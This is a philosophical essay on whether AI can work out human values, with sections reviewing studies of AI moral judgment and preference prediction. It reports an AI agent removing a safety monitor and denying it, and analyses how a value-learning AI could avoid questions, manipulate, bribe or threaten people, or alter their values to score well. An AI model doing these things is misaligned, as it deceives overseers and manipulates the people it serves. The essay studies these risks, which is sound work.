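An idealizing subjectivist would say that the idealized Marta can't be wrong about what is valuable for Marta. She already has every fact, so if there are no independent truths about value, there is nothing left for her to discover. The theory is also meant to base Marta's values on her own concerns, and not on moral facts that might mean nothing to her. But in this case it implies that cruelty is valuable for Marta, a nurse who is horrified by it, which is hard to reconcile with that aim. *On the limits of idealized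 values* accepts that some coherent people could want as much suffering as possible without making any mistake by their own standards, and calls such cases immediate implications of the view.

Carlsmith prefers the view that Marta can refuse to follow her idealized self. He thinks the world and a person's hypothetical selves can determine what she should value only if she lets them, and that "you must actively create yourself, often in the here and now". The best reason for this view is that predicting what someone will value doesn't settle what she should do. The altruist who learns that a certain novel would make her an egoist still has to decide whether to read it. Likewise, Marta can know exactly what her idealized self would value and still have to decide whether to care.

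This lets Marta reject a cruel idealized self, but it also lets Walter reject a kind one. Suppose the idealized Walter would send the servants' children to school. On Carlsmith's view, Walter can still be wrong about how to get what he wants, and he can choose to give his idealized self some authority. But if Walter understands all the facts and chooses to ignore his idealized self, it is hard to say what mistake he has made.

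Yudkowsky could say that Marta doesn't need this freedom. She rejects her idealized self because she cares about her patients, as she did before anyone extrapolated her mind. A procedure that removed this concern misrepresented her, so in rejecting its result she discovers something about her values. But the pleasure her idealized self takes in suffering may also have grown from something already in her mind. Her refusal is a discovery only if her starting state already gave more weight to her concern for her patients than to the source of that pleasure. If it favoured neither, Marta has to decide for herself which to keep.

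## Whether an AI could work out human values better than humans

Marta can't examine her own mind closely enough to know whether it gave more weight to her concern for her patients or to whatever later grew into cruelty. A machine with a detailed model of her mind might be able to tell her. Arbital makes this argument using the example of eating cows. If "right" refers to the result of extrapolating a person's mind, and an intelligent and trustworthy AI tells her that she wouldn't want to eat cows if she thought about it more, she has learned something about whether eating cows is right.

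Arbital compares this to counting sand. Suppose an AI worked out how many grains a man would think were on a beach if he knew everything the AI knew and could think very quickly. He would get the right number, although his brain doesn't determine it. But the AI could also count the grains without modelling anyone, and other people could repeat the count. The question about cows can be answered only by working out what somebody would think.

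### What the argument needs

Suppose Owen eats beef and thinks there is a 20% chance that this is wrong. An AI tells him that he would oppose it if he thought for longer. The report is sure to be true only if:

1. Owen's starting point leads to a definite answer about beef;
2. the AI has a good enough model of his mind;
3. it extrapolates that model by a correct procedure;
4. it reports the result honestly.

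There may be no definite answer, as with Iris, whose view about fish depended on the order in which she heard two arguments. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the AI can't separate Owen's values from his mistakes using his behaviour alone, and Giovanni's competing rules show how much depends on the procedure. Honesty is also a practical problem. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

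Owen can still learn from a report he doesn't fully trust. Suppose there is a definite answer, he is 90% sure of each of the other three premises, and the report is no better than a coin toss if any of those three fails. The report has about an 86% chance of being right, and hearing it should raise his confidence that eating beef is wrong from 20% to about 61%. If he is only 70% sure of each of those three premises, his confidence should rise to about 34%. Treating an unreliable report as a coin toss is generous, because a dishonest AI might give the same report whatever the truth was.

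Owen might believe the AI's report completely and still ask whether eating beef is wrong. The philosopher G. E. Moore used such questions to argue against definitions of "good". If "good" meant "what I would want after extrapolation", the question "Is what I would want after extrapolation good?" would be trivial, but it seems to be a real question. The reply on Arbital is that the two could be identical even if someone might need to think for a long time to see it. That is a fair reply to Moore, but until Owen has done that thinking, he has less reason to treat the report as a moral discovery.

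### Four abilities

When people say that an AI could know our values better than we do, they may mean that it could predict what we think now, predict what we would think after reflection, find arguments that we then accept, or reach correct verdicts by reasoning we can't follow. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

Present judgments are the easiest to test. Researchers can hide some of Owen's answers from the AI and see whether it predicts them. It might even predict them better than his own previous answers do. Suppose he gives his usual answer to a difficult question 90% of the time. If he answers twice, his answers will match only 82% of the time, but an AI that always predicts his usual answer will be right 90% of the time. The AI does better because it filters out his lapses, which doesn't show that his usual answer is right.

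An AI that is good at this may also make people's mistakes harder to correct. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that developers have a commercial reason to build machines that share their users' moral views, because people trust such machines more. If people then leave their moral decisions to the machines, reformers will find it harder to persuade those people. Kenward and Sinclair compare this with English employment law, which still contains rules made for masters and servants, partly because later laws relied on them.

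Kenward and Sinclair think that giving the machines more progressive values would not solve the problem. Engineers would have to choose those values without any democratic authority, and users might resent moral advice from machines, since people tend to dislike anyone who seems to claim the moral high ground. In 2021, they knew of no research that directly tested this reaction.

To test an AI's predictions about reflection, researchers could seal the predictions so that they don't influence the participants, give Owen and 99 others six months to read, visit farms and argue with one another, and then ask for their views. If 80 of the 100 keep their original views, an AI could score 80% by predicting that nobody would change, so the researchers should check whether it identified the 20 who did. Even an excellent result would cover only reflection that people can carry out, because nobody can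 run the experiment for a thousand years or with participants who have ten times as many neurons.

If the AI gives Owen an argument, he can judge it himself instead of trusting the AI's model of him. This is a great advantage, but the fact that the argument persuades him is good evidence for its conclusion only if a bad argument would have failed. Researchers could test this by having the AI argue for a randomly chosen side. Suppose it persuades 80% of people when it defends the view that careful reflection would support, and 60% when it defends the opposite view. Someone who was 50% sure of a conclusion before the AI persuaded them should then be only about 57% sure. The evidence would be better if the argument still convinced people after able critics had answered it.

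The hardest claim to support is that an AI has reached a correct verdict for reasons no human can follow, as with galaxy Joe and his mirrors. People sensibly trust a chess program whose moves they don't understand because they can see it win, but a moral verdict has no such result to observe. A long record of verdicts that seemed strange at first, but that people later came to understand and accept, would be some evidence. However, that evidence would come only from questions people could eventually understand.

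### Checking the answer

In 2026, AI systems solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics, and wrote some of the proofs in a form that a proof checker could verify. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a proof follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. A mathematician who trusts the checker, and has made sure that the theorem means what she thinks it means, doesn't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof or even understand the proof.

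Owen could write a moral argument about beef in the same form, but a checker could confirm only that the conclusion followed from the premises, not that the premises were true.

Under the computational theory, the AI's claim is about the output of a program, so it could in principle also give Owen a checkable proof that applying its chosen extrapolation procedure to its model of him yields a rejection of beef. Owen would then know that the AI had neither miscalculated nor lied about the result. He would still need other reasons to think that the model was accurate and the procedure correct, the premises that philosophers and computer scientists have found hardest to defend.

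OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, similarly contrasts ethics with fields that have objective criteria for success, such as mathematics. In those fields, intelligence can often take the place of detailed rules, but OpenAI holds that intelligence alone doesn't settle which trade-offs to make in ethics. Yudkowsky could agree, and add that intelligence combined with enough information about human minds might settle them. But unless people can check the answer, they can't tell whether an AI has found the right trade-offs or is only good at defending its own.

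In comments on *Reminder*, a LessWrong post about unsolved problems in ethics, Wei Dai argues that nobody has a good enough theory of what counts as good philosophical reasoning, a question studied in metaphilosophy. Without such a theory, developers can't specify how an AI should reason about ethics on someone's behalf, or recognize whether it has done so well. Mathematicians, by contrast, could build proof checkers because they had already worked out what counts as a proof.

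Dai thinks the problem is less urgent for people who already question their values. An AI could keep them safe, provide resources and let them think. But other people have no interest in careful reflection, and their apparent values change arbitrarily as they talk to those around them. To work out what such people value, an AI might have to do their philosophy for them. If it simply gave them godlike power instead, Dai fears the result could be as catastrophic as a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, because in both cases essentially random values would shape the universe.

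Another commenter replied that nobody can stay neutral about how to reason, because a person who never commits to any basic assumptions will never reach a conclusion. The commenter argued that it can therefore be legitimate to trust one's own intuitions now over AI-guided reflection. Dai asked whether people a thousand years ago should have made the same kind of commitment, and would rather wait until people can ask what they would conclude if they adopted certain assumptions and then thought for a hundred years.

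This seems a promising way to use an AI, because the person supplies the assumptions and the AI doesn't have to decide which are correct. Owen could see what he would think about beef under several sets of assumptions. But he would still have to choose among them, and the commenter is right that he can't choose without relying on some way of reasoning he already has.

### A reason to tamper

An AI that learns values from people may also have a reason to interfere with that learning. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015) illustrates this with an example from a comedy sketch. An AI thinks there is a 50% chance that it ought to bake cakes and a 50% chance that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or kill three people, and it can first ask its programmer which is right.

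A badly designed AI judges its future actions by its present values, on which each cake and each death is worth 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, worth 0.5, or kill three people, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, worth 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

Under a better design, the AI judges each future action by the values it will have when it acts. A cake will be worth 1 if the programmer says "cake", and three deaths will be worth 3 if the programmer says "death". If both answers are equally likely, asking is worth 2 on average, so the AI asks. But the problem returns if the AI can guess the programmer's answer.

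| Situation | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown, AI judges by its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Answer unknown, AI judges by its future values | 2 | 1.5 |
| AI expects to hear "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |
| AI expects to hear "cake", but can make three cakes or cause one death | 3 | 1.5 |

In the third row, the AI avoids the question so it can keep valuing deaths, which are easier to produce. In the last row, it would give up other things it values to get the answer "cake".

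Armstrong's remedy is a rule called "conservation of expected ethics". If the AI knows it will hear "cake", it should value cakes already, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. More generally, it should not expect any of its actions to raise its confidence in a particular set of values. But an AI that follows this rule can still have a reason not to ask. Suppose it doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier to produce, and expects to hear that the right option is the harder one. Its confidence in cakes stays at 50% whether it asks or not, but asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5. Armstrong extends the rule to cover what the AI would believe given any further fact, but admits that it isn't clear how to build an AI that follows the extended rule.

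Armstrong also describes an AI that receives compensation whenever its values change, so that it expects no gain or loss from the change. It has no reason to resist or seek correction, or to protect the equipment that delivers it. It would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now, and the design doesn't ensure that its final values are good.

The AI in these examples changes the answers people give. It might question them when they are tired, or ask about either Switch or Push, depending on which judgment it aims to generalize from. In extreme cases, it might bribe or threaten them. An AI rewarded for matching people's values could go further and change those values, like the machine that made its programmer love iron atoms. Suppose developers reward an AI for predicting what Owen will say about beef next month, and he is evenly torn. If it leaves him alone, it will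 be right half the time. If it talks him into a firm view either way, it will be right every time.

Fixing the target at an earlier time removes this reward. The AI would have to work out what Owen, as he was on 1 January, would conclude after reflection. Nothing it did to him in February could change the correct answer, just as the murder pill can't change what is right.

But somebody still has to score the AI's answers. If the developers ask Owen in March what his January self would have concluded, the AI again gains by influencing him, and if they rely on a record of his mind, it gains by altering the record. If Owen is like Iris, and his January self could have reached either of two views, the AI could choose which to report. A fixed target also removes only one motive for changing Owen, so the AI could still change him for an unrelated reason.

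A target set early may also preserve bad values, as a record of people's values made in 1800 would. Extrapolation can correct those values only if people's minds at the time already contained what was needed to reject them, and the procedure finds it.

### Advice and action

It might be wrong for an AI to empty Owen's refrigerator even if it knew that he would come to oppose eating beef. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 rule for helping Fred, a friend could empty it only if Owen would readily agree. Yudkowsky added that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

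Suppose a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, and Fred indignantly orders it to obey. Yudkowsky didn't think you would help Fred by giving him a genie that would then grant the wish, and he saw little moral difference between killing Fred that way and shooting him. But he also didn't want a newly built AI to guess what people would want. If their extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, he thought the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

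The rule for friends rests partly on how badly people predict one another and partly on their urge to meddle. A machine may eventually predict Owen much better than his friends can. Machines didn't evolve an urge to meddle, but an AI rewarded in training for matching people's values can acquire a similar motive.

OpenAI's current policy is close to Yudkowsky's rule for friends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage OpenAI added in October 2026. In it, OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately. For example, the model can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat a prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made, and OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

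Mowshowitz reads this as a policy of warning people that they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead, as Fred's genie did. The policy is safer than the genie because, as Constantin reports, OpenAI keeps some firm limits to protect people. OpenAI also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model Claude. Its summary says Anthropic wants Claude to be a good and wise agent that can handle real decisions, including "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". So Claude is meant to use moral judgment, not only follow rules. But Anthropic also wants Claude to put safety above ethics when the two seem to conflict, where safety means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Anthropic explains that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that nobody intended,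 so people need to be able to stop them. It doesn't claim that safety ultimately matters more than ethics.

Anthropic's reason for deference would weaken if people could establish that an AI's values and reasoning were sound. OpenAI gives a reason that doesn't depend on how reliable the models are. In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI says that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a great many people, and it wants to leave them room to decide for themselves.

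A defender of the computational theory can accept that reason too. Owen may care about making up his own mind as well as about cows, and an accurate model of his values would have to include both. If he cares enough about deciding for himself, the AI could be right to leave the beef in his refrigerator even if it correctly predicts that he would come to oppose eating it.

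## What tests of AI moral judgment show

An AI would need to know what Owen thinks about beef now before it could tell him what he would think after long reflection. Researchers can check predictions about present opinions against people's own answers, and have done so for several thousand people.

### Predicting one person's answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours on their life and opinions. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as politics, religion and family, and answered them again two weeks later. For each participant, the researchers gave a language model what that person had told them, instructed it to imitate the person, and compared its answers with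 survey answers the model had not been given. The results below come from the revised version of the study, which mainly uses the model Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source of the prediction | Answers that match the participant's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| Model given only facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
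| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is the benchmark for the others. Suppose Owen answers 100 questions and changes 20 of his answers two weeks later. A simulation that gave exactly his second set of answers would match only 80 of his first, so it would be unfair to expect 100. But a model could match more than 80 by always predicting his usual answers, because it would avoid his lapses.

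A model given no information about Owen could still score 59.3% by always giving the most common answer. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency. Some researchers divide a simulation's score by that consistency, which makes the score look higher. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) mentions the best-known figure of this kind, 85% for interview-based simulations. On that scale, giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%.

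Participants also played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. These games are closer to moral conduct than surveys are, but the interviews didn't make the simulations better at predicting people's choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, and 0.27 with only basic facts. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated people chose the most profitable option more often than the real ones did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. Denny's friends saw a similar gap between words and conduct when he said he cared about distant children but bought a piano.

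Other researchers build "digital twins", simulations of particular people, from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. When participants repeated 17 of its tasks, their answers agreed 81.72% on average with their earlier ones. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their human counterparts in 19 studies. For answers on a scale, its main measure and the 81.72% figure both give partial credit for near misses. Partial credit can produce high scores even when the twins capture no differences between people. If people's answers are spread evenly from 1 to 5, twins that all answer 3 score 70% on average.

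*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) uses a stricter measure. For each question, the researchers subtracted the average answer from each person's answer, leaving only how that person differed from the average. They did this for 2,058 people and 49 questions on two occasions about four weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of differences was 0.612, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. They estimate that about 61% of the variation between individuals was stable, which is the most a twin could predict.

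They argue that adding detail to a twin's description doesn't make the twin faithful to the individual. This seems to conflict with the 12-point improvement in the survey simulations. The kind of question may explain the difference. Many tasks in the twin dataset are behavioural experiments, and richer descriptions also didn't improve predictions in the money games.

### What a patient would have wanted

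Medicine already requires people to predict one another's values. When a patient can't make decisions, most American states direct doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, who should choose as the patient would have. To test surrogates, researchers describe a possible illness to a patient who can still decide, ask what treatment she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer.

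Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences about 68% of the time, across 16 studies and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates on the same scenarios, which were probably easier than average.

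These percentages can make surrogates look better at understanding a patient than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so guessing "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

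Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.18 for the clot-dissolving drug and slightly below zero for a choice about joining a certain kind of clinical trial. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates do no better than chance. The stroke results give that claim some support, but we can't judge it from the 68% figure without knowing how often a guess would have been right.

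It is also unclear whether discussing treatment helps surrogates predict what patients want. Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from explicit discussion, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes two studies in which surrogates who had heard the patient's views predicted better. Median agreement in that review was 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

AI models have so far predicted patients' preferences about as well as relatives, or slightly better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best of its three models was right 70.6% of the time, and all three outperformed the participants' own partners.

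Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, propose training a language model on information about one patient to serve as that patient's "digital psychological twin". They haven't yet finished and formally tested a detailed prototype. Part of their case is that interview-based simulations predict people's attitudes with about 85% accuracy. But that figure is relative to how consistently the participants gave the same answers themselves, so the simulations matched fewer than 85% of their answers.

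Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that such a model would add nothing. If the patient's messages and records show what she wanted, doctors can read them. If they don't, the model will rely on what similar people want, while its answer appears to reflect her own wishes. The second point seems right, but the first leaves out evidence that is scattered or indirect. In the American interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, but gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A model could collect such hints from thousands of messages that no doctor has time to read.

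Nobody can fully check a prediction of what a real incapacitated patient would want. Earp and colleagues point out that she can't confirm it while incapacitated, and that if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she would say. Healthy people's wishes about the end of life change too. About 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, so even an accurate record of what a patient once wanted may not match what she would choose now.

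### Advice that people prefer

Another way to test an AI is to ask people whether its moral advice is good. Early results came from models that are now old. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) asked 299 American adults to compare moral judgments by GPT-4 with those of university students, without saying which were which. The adults rated GPT-4's more highly.

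The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes a study in which Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and about equally nuanced. In an earlier part of the study, 501 people also preferred explanations by the weaker GPT-3.5 to those of ordinary Americans, though the differences were small.

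People without training in ethics might miss subtle mistakes, so *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) surveyed business students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy as well as the general public. The study used 20 of Appiah's columns, all published after GPT-4's release, and gave GPT-4 one example of his writing so that its advice would sound like his. When participants chose the more useful advice without knowing its source, they picked GPT-4's 57% of the time overall, with 59.6% for the general public, 55.5% for the experts and 51.3% for the students. The experts' slight preference could easily be due to chance because there were so few of them.

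In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues varied what participants knew.

| What participants saw | Chose the human expert |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

People were much more willing to take an AI's advice after seeing it, and hiding the labels had a smaller effect in the same direction. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, likewise found that people were less likely to agree with a moral judgment if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Typing errors and the length of a reply also influenced agreement. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) argues, in reply to Aharoni and colleagues, that GPT-4 was rated highly because of its style.

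A typing error has no bearing on whether Owen should eat beef, so these ratings partly measure how persuasive the writing is, not only how sound it is. Having the models argue for randomly chosen sides would help separate the two.

### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning rather than how well its answers match popular opinion. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention that patients have a stake in a decision about AI and mental health, or to justify a trade-off between two duties. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for something essential. Another AI model checks which criteria the reasoning meets.

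On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations against one another. Models that did well in mathematics or programming were not noticeably better at moral reasoning.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this result underestimates the models. A philosopher writing criteria tries to list everything that matters, while a model answering a dilemma may follow one line of thought and leave things out. So they asked the models to write lists too. On 100 dilemmas, three leading models' lists included 83.6–89.0% of what the philosophers had listed, whereas the same models' ordinary answers scored 68.2–71.9%. The models' lists also contained many relevant considerations that the philosophers had missed.

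The comparison is fairer, but it may also be much easier. The lists from LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points, more than those of one leading model. Its ordinary answers scored only 53.5%. Many models seem able to list what might matter in a dilemma, but a good list of considerations doesn't show how to weigh them. Giovanni already knew about the suit, the drowning child and the distant child, but he had trouble deciding which of his beliefs to give up.

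Neither test determines which verdict is correct. To check that it was neutral, *MoReBench* had two groups of experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases. The two groups' arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference small enough to be chance. This neutrality is sensible for dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, but it means a high score is evidence of careful reasoning and not of a correct verdict.

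The scores also don't measure conduct. In about two-fifths of the dilemmas, the model has to decide what it would do as an agent acting on its own, but the judge sees only what it writes. A model could identify an act as harmful, earn full marks, and still commit that act during a real task.

### Human errors and new ones

Language models learn from human writing, which contains people's mistakes as well as their values. People tend to judge harm from doing something more severely than equal harm from doing nothing. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that language models show the same bias more strongly. They also have a yes–no bias that people lack, so their advice can depend on how someone phrases the question. A model that leaned toward "no" would advise Owen to keep eating beef if he asked whether he should stop, and to stop if he asked whether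 he should continue.

Rewording a moral dilemma can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) described each dilemma in three ways. A model's usual answer was the same for all three versions in only 50–75% of the dilemmas, depending on the model, although each model still ranked the dilemmas in much the same order.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' verdicts on personal conflicts changed with the way of asking, for example when the instructions were moved. When a model had found nobody at fault, its verdict changed under at least one of four ways of asking in 82.8% of cases. Models that reason at length before answering were no more stable. When models checked their own reasoning under every way of asking, their verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never checked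 it. The models may have checked more often in difficult cases, so this doesn't prove that checking made them less stable.

### Many rounds of reflection

These studies test whether a model can predict what people think now, not what they would think after reflection. The survey participants answered the same questions again after a few weeks, but nobody gave them opposing arguments in the meantime or asked them to think the questions through. The patients reported what they would choose at the time of the study. If Owen has never questioned eating beef, a model could predict all his present answers and still be wrong about what he would think after six months of reading and argument.

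A few experiments examine whether AI models' moral views settle, most simply by asking the same question repeatedly. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two older models by asking each 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and usually avoided a clear answer in the rest. Two separate runs would therefore give the same kind of response only about a third of the time. The other model, o1-mini, said yes 99.2% of the time, so two of its runs would agree about 98% of the time. This consistency isn't evidence that o1-mini was right, because a model with a fixed bias would be just as consistent.

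*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had pairs of models, now old, debate 1,000 personal conflicts from an internet forum for up to four rounds and let them revise their views. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed immediately on 66.1% of the conflicts, agreed later on 24.5%, and did not agree on 9.4%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not agree on 17.4%. Four rounds allow little time for reflection, and agreement may only mean that one model gave in. A more direct test of path dependence would give copies of one model the same arguments in different orders.

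Some evidence suggests that the copies might end up disagreeing. *Beyond Sycophancy* also measured how far models moved toward a moral view that differed from their own. Models adopted views fairly close to their own but sharply resisted those beyond a certain distance, which varied by model and tended to be greater in newer ones. Iris responded to arguments about fish in much the same way, and her final view depended on which argument came first. The finding covers a model's response to a single opposing view, so it is still a guess that the order of many arguments would have lasting effects.

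Researchers have also tried to make models more coherent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a mathematical version of reflective equilibrium that can run on language models, and links greater coherence with greater accuracy and truthfulness. This is encouraging for questions with known answers, where researchers can measure accuracy, but ethics has no agreed answers to check against.

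*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a reason not to assume that consistent moral verdicts are correct. The researchers trained a model by rewarding it for its own moral arguments. After training, changing the order of the options reversed its verdict in 6.6% of difficult cases, down from 14.3%, and its advice was more direct. But it accepted the user's way of framing a problem more often, in 7.5% of cases instead of 5.2%. It might also firmly tell both people in a quarrel that they were right. When the researchers presented the same conflict from each person's point of view, the trained model sided with whoever was telling the story 44.0% of the time, almost as often as before training.
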